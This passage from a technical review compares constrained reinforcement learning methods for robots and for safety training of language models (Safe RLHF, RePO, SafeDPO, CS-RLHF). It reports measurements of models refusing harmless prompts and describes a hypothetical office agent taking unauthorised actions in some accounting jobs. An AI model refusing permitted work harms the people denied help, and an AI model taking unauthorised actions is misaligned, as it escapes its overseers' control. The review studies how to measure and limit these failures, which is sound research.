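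On both machines, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the policy from domain randomisation drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality. The costs followed the same pattern when As and colleagues trained the Go1 with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

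They also compared SPiDR with Queeney and Benosman's RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty). On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU trained only with the simulator's default parameters, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomised settings was the main reason for the falls. They also think the two methods could be combined.

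The real trials were a limited test of immediate safety. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it on the real machine until the cost is close to the limit. If the starting value is high enough, the first policy is safe without any real data, but the later policies, which earn more reward, depend on real trials. All the trials also used the same car and the same Go1, so they show how the method performs on only two machines.

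The simulated tests covered six tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, three walking or running robots, a navigation task and the race car. SPiDR met the limit on all six, while domain randomisation and training in one nominal setting did not. SPiDR and RAMU performed similarly on the pole and the walking or running robots. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method within the limit and did much better than RAMU. SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in the test environment on the car and all three walking or running robots.

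These tests mainly measure the effect of simulator error. In five of the tasks, the test environments varied properties that training had held fixed, such as pole length, the friction under a running robot, or the navigating agent's mass. In the race car task, the training model left out the forces between tyre and ground. A limit on every training setting would not have covered any of these changes.

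For the real machines, the published results don't show how much of the violation comes from simulator error and how much from averaging, because As and colleagues don't report the cost in each training setting. For the simulated race car, they widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and domain randomisation was still unsafe. That could be due to the missing tyre forces. But a wider range adds gentle settings as well as harsh ones, and an averaged limit lets the gentle ones offset the harsh ones. A clearer test would be to train with a limit on every simulated setting and measure how much of the real violation remained.

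### Planning for the worst dynamics

Robust constrained reinforcement learning replaces beliefs with an uncertainty set U, which contains every version of the dynamics that the designer wants to guard against. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, state the problem as

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of J_r(π, P)

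subject to J_c(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

This is a worst-task constraint in which each possible dynamics P is a task. If the real machine's dynamics are in the set, its expected cost is within the limit, however unlikely the designer thought they were.

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action. The worst case can then be a floor that is slippery at every corner and sticky on every straight, although a real floor may have the same friction throughout. This assumption lets methods compute the worst case one step at a time, but it can make the policy more cautious than necessary. A common rectangular set is the contamination set, in which the next state follows a nominal model with probability 1 − δ and can be any state with probability δ. The experiments in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* set δ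 to 0.2 and 0.3, so an adversary could choose the next state in at least one step out of five on average.

RAMU lies between averaging and the worst case. It uses a distribution over possible dynamics for each state and action, and applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the expected future cost instead of taking the mean. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst of a set of reweighted distributions. Unlike the earlier CVaR over tasks, which ranks whole tasks, RAMU determines the worst dynamics separately at every step. It needs data from only one training environment, which helps when engineers have no adjustable simulator.

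Queeney and colleagues also need only one training environment. Their method shifts the next state in each observed transition by a limited amount, towards higher cost when it learns costs and towards lower reward when it learns rewards. These shifts are only calculated, so the robot doesn't have to experience them.

Evaluating reward and cost under separate worst-case dynamics matters because the dynamics that are worst for reward may not be worst for cost. Suppose a robot makes 4 deliveries and has 1 collision per shift on a sticky floor, but makes 8 deliveries and has 5 collisions on a slippery one. Its worst reward is 4 and its worst cost is 5, but neither floor gives both. With a multiplier λ of 1, reward minus cost is 3 on either floor, while the worst reward minus the worst cost is −1. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent therefore can't treat r − λc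 as a single reward the way it can when the dynamics are fixed.

### Why strong duality can fail

The usual proof of strong duality requires the set of occupation measures to be convex, which it may not be under worst-case dynamics. That breaks the proof but doesn't show that there is a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a gap.

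The agent starts at home, where it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with an unknown probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. If it succeeds, the agent spends one step away and then returns. Each step at home has a reward of 1. It also has a cost of 1, and a limit on the total cost forces the agent to spend some minimum time away. Reward and cost are therefore equal for any given p, but the worst case for reward is p = 0.25, when leaving is easiest, while the worst case for cost is p = 0.75, when leaving is hardest.

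With γ = 0.5 and a limit of 1.9, the agent has to try to leave at least 42% of the time it is at home. At 42%, its worst-case reward is about 1.727, the highest of any policy that meets the limit. The lowest upper bound from the multipliers is about 1.755, a gap of about 0.027. (The numerical illustration by Ma and colleagues has a much larger gap, 21/22, but it uses a limit that no policy can meet.) At the best multiplier, about 2.45, never trying to leave and always trying score equally, and both score higher than the 42% policy. Training with exact best responses would therefore alternate between them and never settle on the best policy.

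Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers with a method called RRPO (rectified robust policy optimisation). It adapts CRPO, the switching method described earlier, and keeps track of the reward of the best acceptable policy so far. After computing the worst-case reward and costs of the current policy, it does one of three things:

- If a cost is too high, it takes a step to lower that cost.
- If the costs are acceptable but the reward has fallen below the record by more than a tolerance, it takes a step to raise the reward.
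- If the costs and the reward are all acceptable, it saves the policy and updates the record.

As printed, the last case leaves the policy unchanged, so a working version presumably takes a reward step there too. CRPO returns one of its saved policies at random, while RRPO returns the best one it has recorded. On a simulated running robot, returning the best policy made the final policy's reward vary much less.

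The guarantee for RRPO weakens as the designer becomes less sure of the dynamics and the uncertainty set grows. After T steps, the bounds on lost reward and constraint violation each have one term proportional to 1/√T and another proportional to the width of the set, which more training does not remove. An earlier version of the paper left out the second term, and Ma and colleagues added it after readers found an error in the proof.

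Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had already proved, in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, that strong duality is recovered under Slater's condition if the agent draws one policy at random for each episode. This is the same remedy as for task-blind policies. In the example, the agent would use a policy that never tries to leave in 55% of episodes and one that always tries in the other 45%. Its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its reward is 1.755, which closes the gap.

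This solution depends on having many episodes. If a factory drew a policy once for each robot and never changed it, 55% of the robots could have an expected cost of 2, above the limit.

Even with strong duality, finding the best policy for a given multiplier can be hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual approach of choosing the best action state by state can't work in general under worst-case dynamics. It does work for the contamination set if there is a failure state that ends the episode with no reward and every constraint violated. The worst possible next state is then always the failure state, so planning for the worst case has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1 − δ.

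Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. Standard training used a discount factor of 0.95, and the robust versions used 0.925 and 0.90. After 25 rounds of training, each final policy used one of the 25 trained policies, chosen at random for each episode. When they changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering, the policies trained with smaller discount factors met the constraints more often.

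### How much reward robustness gives up

In Ma and colleagues' example, suppose the true p is 0.5. An agent trained only for this value earns a reward of 1.90, with its cost at the limit of 1.9. An agent trained for the whole range of p earns 1.81, about 5% less. But if p is actually 0.75, the first agent's cost is 1.95, which exceeds the limit.

Published experiments show a similar trade-off, mostly in plots. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compared methods on randomly generated decision problems, a frozen lake with holes and a simulated taxi. Ordinary training earned more reward than the robust method but violated the constraint under the worst-case dynamics. In a grid world, Ma and colleagues found that ordinary CRPO took a short path that became unsafe when the floor was slippery, while RRPO took a longer, safe one. Queeney and colleagues report that in disturbed environments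 their method still performed well and was significantly safer than standard safe reinforcement learning.

Robust training doesn't always reduce reward when the policy is used. SPiDR's slower driving helped the real car reach its goal. Under some changes to the steering, Zhang and colleagues' more robust racing policies earned more reward and met more constraints. In both cases, the standard policy lost reward because the dynamics differed from those in training.

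A policy that breaks the limit is also a poor baseline for measuring lost reward, since some of its reward may come from the violation. A fairer baseline would be a policy from ordinary training, with the simulated limit tightened until the real cost was acceptable. As and colleagues tried simulated limits of 7.5 and 0 on the race car. Tightening the limit lowered the real cost, but even at 0 the car exceeded the intended limit, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy with zero cost in simulation.

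## Language models: each prompt as a task

People ask language models about everything from cooking to committing crimes. If each prompt counts as a task, the model is a task-aware policy, because it reads the prompt before it answers. An episode is one response, and its cost is a score for how harmful that response is. A model can meet a limit on average cost even if it gives harmful answers to a few prompts, because its harmless answers to most prompts bring the average down.

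### Safe RLHF and its averaged limit

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with higher predicted reward, while a penalty on KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting version.

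A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore separated them in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a cost model.

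The cost model learns from the rankings to give the more harmful of two responses a higher cost, and from the labels to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The formula used for the labels gives a response with cost C a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) of being unsafe, so a cost of 0 means a probability of 50%, a cost of 5 means 99.3%, a cost of −5 means 0.7%, and a cost of −10 means 0.005%.

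Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every response: C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model might give. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they replace it with a limit on the average over prompts and responses:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ −b

The buffer b is meant to control the probability of a harmful response, but it does so only loosely. Suppose no response can have a cost below −20 and the limit on the average is −5. By the earlier bound for negative costs, up to 75% of responses could still be unsafe. This could happen if three quarters of responses had costs just above 0 and the rest had costs of −20.

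Safe RLHF enforces the average limit with one Lagrange multiplier λ. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best policy for a fixed λ:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( [R(x, y) − λC(x, y)]/β )

Here π_ref is the starting model, R is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. All prompts share the same weight λ on cost, as in the earlier argument about averaged limits. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse a request or to give a harmful answer, and the harmful answer's cost is 10 higher than that of refusing. If λ is 0.4, the trained model is more likely to give the harmful answer than to refuse whenever the harmful answer's reward is more than 4 higher.

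*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, which also limits the average cost. SACPO trains the model for helpfulness and then for safety, or the other way round. Each step can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. In theory, the two steps give the same policy as training for both goals at once, because the exponential in the formula above splits into one factor for reward and one for cost. The designer chooses λ in advance. Wachi and colleagues also note that Slater's condition is easy to meet here, since a model can refuse whenever an answer might be unsafe.

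### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones under an average limit. In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

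The cost scale makes this worse. Lowering a safe response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of harm by less than one percentage point, but it allows another response's cost to rise from 0 to 5, which raises that response's probability of harm from 50% to 99%. Most of the offset comes from lowering the cost of responses that were already safe, which prevents almost no harm.

To show the effect with real responses, Peng and colleagues selected a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B, before any safety training, had an average cost below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. They then trained the model on this set and on two others where its average cost was near or above the limit, running each method five times. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method,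 RePO. This is good evidence that training with an average limit does little to make a model safer once its average cost is low enough.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that, after safety training, a language model can meet a safety limit on average even though many of its responses are unsafe. They generated five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. With λ = 0.4, their model had an average cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26. They considered this setting the best because it met the cost limit of 0 with more reward than the alternative, λ = 1. But the costs had a spread of 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, about 49% of the responses would have been unsafe.

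The true share could be quite different, because the costs may not follow a bell curve. For the public Safe RLHF model, the same calculation gives about 13% unsafe, while Peng and colleagues measured 9% on other prompts. Five responses per prompt would have been enough to roughly estimate each prompt's expected cost, but the main comparison by Liu and colleagues gives only overall means and spreads.

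### How RePO penalises each unsafe response

RePO (rectified policy optimisation) replaces each response's cost with its positive part, so a safe response counts as 0 however low its score. The objective is

maximise E[ R(x, y) − λC(x, y)₊ ] − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

In the two-prompt example, the average positive part is 2.5, so the −10 no longer hides the unsafe response. Each round of training works as follows:

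1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate a response to each, and score it with the reward and cost models.
2. Put responses with a cost of at most 0 in a safe group and the others in an unsafe group.
3. For the safe group, update the model to raise reward only. For the unsafe group, update it to raise reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups' updates on a similar scale.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the average positive part over the whole batch, up to a fixed maximum.

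The split is needed because the training algorithm uses advantages rather than the costs themselves. An advantage compares a choice with the model's average behaviour. An unsafe response can have a lower cost than average, so clipping the advantage at zero would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The weight λ never falls, as in the positive-part methods for control described earlier. For Alpaca-7B, it started at 1 and could rise to 15. If half of the responses were unsafe with an average cost of 10, λ would rise by 0.5 per round at the published step size and reach its maximum after 28 rounds. RePO would then apply a fixed penalty.

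Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to enforcing the limit on every response, but the proof lets λ grow without bound. If λ is capped, some violations may remain if the reward for them is high enough. A language model also normally gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so it can come close to meeting the limit on every response but can't meet it exactly.

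RePO constrains the cost of every response, although Peng and colleagues describe it as constraining every prompt. This is stricter than limiting each prompt's expected cost. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a harmless answer (cost −10) 90% of the time and a harmful one (cost 5) 10% of the time. Its expected cost for that prompt is −8.5, so it meets a per-prompt limit of 0. But someone who submits the prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. RePO penalises the harmful answer whenever it comes up in training.

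Limiting each prompt's expected cost would therefore stop compensation between prompts but not between different responses to the same prompt.

### Results on two small models

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. Both are far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The costs, helpfulness scores and first column of safety rates come from the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The last column comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged responses to about 500 other prompts.

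| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | – | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | – | 21.98% |
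| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF had similar average costs, but 3.9% of RePO's responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4% of Safe RLHF's. One would expect this difference if clipping stops very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. But the Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca-7B were public models trained by other teams, so they may have differed from the RePO version in other ways.

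On Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained all the models themselves. RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's and lowered the average cost much further, so its higher safety rate could come partly from stronger training overall. A fairer test would have tightened Safe RLHF's limit until the two methods had the same average cost. However, Peng and colleagues never let Safe RLHF's multiplier fall below 1, so training kept lowering costs after the average had met the limit. An ordinary multiplier could have fallen to 0, which might have made the model less safe.

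Of the methods in the table, only SACPO missed the average limit, on Llama3.2-3B. Peng and colleagues reused the settings Wachi and colleagues had published for Alpaca-7B. A different starting model may need a different λ, so this result shows the risk of fixing λ in advance more than any weakness of average limits.

The cost model that scored the responses was also used to train RePO and Safe RLHF, so its scores may have favoured them over SACPO. GPT-4o rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, the reverse of the cost model's ranking. It still rated RePO the safest overall.

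GPT-4o's ratings also varied greatly with the type of prompt:

| Alpaca-7B, safe according to GPT-4o | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| Controversial topics | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Requests for hateful speech | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Physically dangerous advice | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |

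Even with a penalty on every unsafe response, about half of RePO's answers on physical safety were unsafe. One reason may be that the cost model doesn't recognise this kind of harm well. Clipping can't penalise a harmful response that the cost model rates as safe. The set on controversial topics, where SACPO did best, had only 40 prompts.

### Does limiting every response cause more refusals?

A model can meet any safety limit by refusing too many prompts. Peng and colleagues didn't test directly for over-refusal. Their safety tests used no set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and they measured helpfulness on the same prompts as safety.

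The reward model may also count a long refusal as helpful. When asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B declined in one sentence, while the RePO version declined at length and added advice about online privacy. RePO's 1.01 gain in helpfulness therefore doesn't rule out over-refusal.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, provide better evidence. Their method also aims at a limit on every response, but it works by changing the training data for DPO. Each pair consists of a more helpful and a less helpful response, with a safety label for each:

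- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If only the less helpful response is safe, the two swap places, so the model learns to prefer the safe one.
- If both responses are unsafe, the method discards the pair.

An optional margin pushes the probabilities of safe and unsafe responses further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal solution gives unsafe responses zero probability if the starting model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt.

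They tested the method on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, resemble harmful ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
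| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful responses but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm those responses could do. Even with zero failures in 200 prompts, up to about 1.5% of similar prompts could still produce a harmful response, assuming the 200 were a random sample.

The two methods scored almost the same in a human evaluation, in which five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The model before safety training scored 0.43 and 0.868, so both methods made it much less helpful on these questions. The stricter limit may therefore matter most on prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, which XSTest was designed to include.

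SafeDPO also differs from Safe RLHF in its whole training procedure, so the extra refusals may not all come from the stricter limit.

### The case for keeping an average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately keep an average limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ( E[C(x, y)] − d )₊

with a fixed weight λ. The positive part comes after the averaging, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. With the costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of 0, the penalty would be zero. Pandit and colleagues argue that enforcing the limit on every response would require controlling the worst case over all possible responses, which would make training brittle. Yet they also write that guarantees for individual cases are essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

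RePO averages the clipped costs of the responses in a batch, so in a batch of 128, one extreme response contributes only 1/128 of its cost to the average. The argument about brittleness applies to a method that minimises the single worst violation, so it doesn't apply to RePO.

The theory behind CS-RLHF is no reason to prefer average limits either. Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. The same proof works if each response's excess is clipped before averaging, as long as some policy keeps every response within the limit, as one that always refuses normally would. The average clipped excess is then at most ε.

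CS-RLHF itself penalises individual responses when the model is in use. It generates several candidate answers and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any excess cost. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. With the same procedure, Safe RLHF produced 49 safe answers and 44 that were both safe and helpful. This selection rule avoids the supposed brittleness because it compares only ten answers.

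A stronger reason to average is that cost models make mistakes. A per-response penalty discourages every safe answer that the cost model wrongly rates as unsafe, while in an average, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. They argue that this is partly due to ranking, because the model must give one of two safe responses a higher cost, and many such comparisons can raise a safe response's cost above zero.

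That error rate is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results. In their tests, Safe RLHF's cost model rated 44% of the untrained Alpaca-7B's responses as safe, and GPT-4o rated 48% of a sample from the same dataset as safe. If the cost model had rejected nine out of ten safe responses, it should have rated closer to 5% as safe. The two teams may have used different versions of the cost model or different cut-offs.

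Pandit and colleagues replace this cost model with a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. This reduces compensation even under an average limit, because a very safe response can no longer lower the average by an unbounded amount. In the two-prompt example, the costs would be close to 0 and 1 instead of −10 and 5, so their average would be about 0.5 and would violate any lower limit. With a limit of 0.1, at most one response in ten could have a cost of 1, but those harmful responses could all be about one subject, such as poisons.

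Pandit and colleagues tested the new cost model and the new penalty separately and together, with human evaluators judging the responses:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

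The better cost model helped more than the new penalty when each was used alone, and the two together helped most. But all four versions limit the average, so the experiment doesn't show whether a per-response penalty would be brittle. Testing this would require a fifth version with the new cost model and RePO's clipping.

CS-RLHF can also become too cautious. With λ fixed at 30, all tested responses were in the safe region, but many had low rewards. Once the best policy meets the limit, a higher weight on the positive part shouldn't change it, so the loss of reward probably came from training. Average limits don't reliably prevent this loss.

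On XSTest, human reviewers judged that the final CS-RLHF model answered 225 of the 250 harmless prompts appropriately and correctly refused 191 of the 200 harmful ones. Safe RLHF answered 221 appropriately and correctly refused 179. CS-RLHF was therefore safer than Safe RLHF without refusing more harmless prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable with SafeDPO's because the judges and training data were different.

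### Limits by kind of harm, by prompt and by agent task

A designer who finds per-response limits too strict could set a separate limit for each kind of harm. Safe RLHF merges its 14 harm categories into one safety label and one cost, so a low risk of privacy violations can offset a high risk of violence. Wachi and colleagues show that SACPO can handle several safety measures, each with its own limit.

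*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further in theory. It allows separate limits on harms such as toxicity, deception and privacy violations, and requires every policy run during training to meet all of them, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries in order to collect human feedback. A safe later policy therefore can't make up for an unsafe earlier one.

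A limit for each kind of harm is still different from a limit for each kind of prompt. A model could meet an average limit on privacy violations while revealing the addresses of private citizens, if it protected the privacy of celebrities well enough to keep the average low. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat the two groups of prompts as separate tasks. The violation rate is also easier to estimate for a group than for a single prompt, because each group contains many responses.

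Much recent work still constrains a single average across prompts. The language model experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires expected harmfulness to be at most 0, as Safe RLHF does. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem from single responses to continuing conversations and proves that its algorithms converge. Adding up costs over a conversation also allows compensation within it, because many polite replies with negative costs could offset one dangerous instruction.

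Other researchers try to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. High confidence in an average would fill that gap but not stop safe responses to some prompts from compensating for unsafe responses to others. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise Safe RLHF and SACPO for offering little protection against rare but catastrophic behaviour, and propose a risk-aware method. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for responses that are safe with probability one by guiding the model as it generates them, without retraining it.

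The choice of limit may matter even more for agents that use tools, because a single action, such as deleting a database, can do all the harm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) argues that even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable. It also presents Safe RLHF-style constrained training as a stronger safeguard than reward alone, but a limit on average cost can still allow such outputs.

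Suppose an office agent does ten kinds of jobs equally often, and its developer allows unauthorised actions in at most 1% of jobs on average. The agent could meet this limit while taking such actions in 10% of its accounting jobs and in none of the others. The d/p bound allows no more than 10%, because a count of unauthorised actions can't be negative. If the developer instead limited the average of a learned harm score that can be negative, the score in accounting could exceed the bound, because negative scores in other jobs would offset it.

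The experiments on RePO, SafeDPO and CS-RLHF all score written responses, so they don't show how these limits affect an agent's actions. SafeVLA does test actions, using simulated household robots, but it sets limits for kinds of cost rather than for tasks.

A direct test would use a tool-using agent to compare an average limit, per-task limits, and a limit on every attempt. It would need to report violations and unnecessary refusals for each kind of job. Developers could estimate each job's expected cost by running it many times in simulation.
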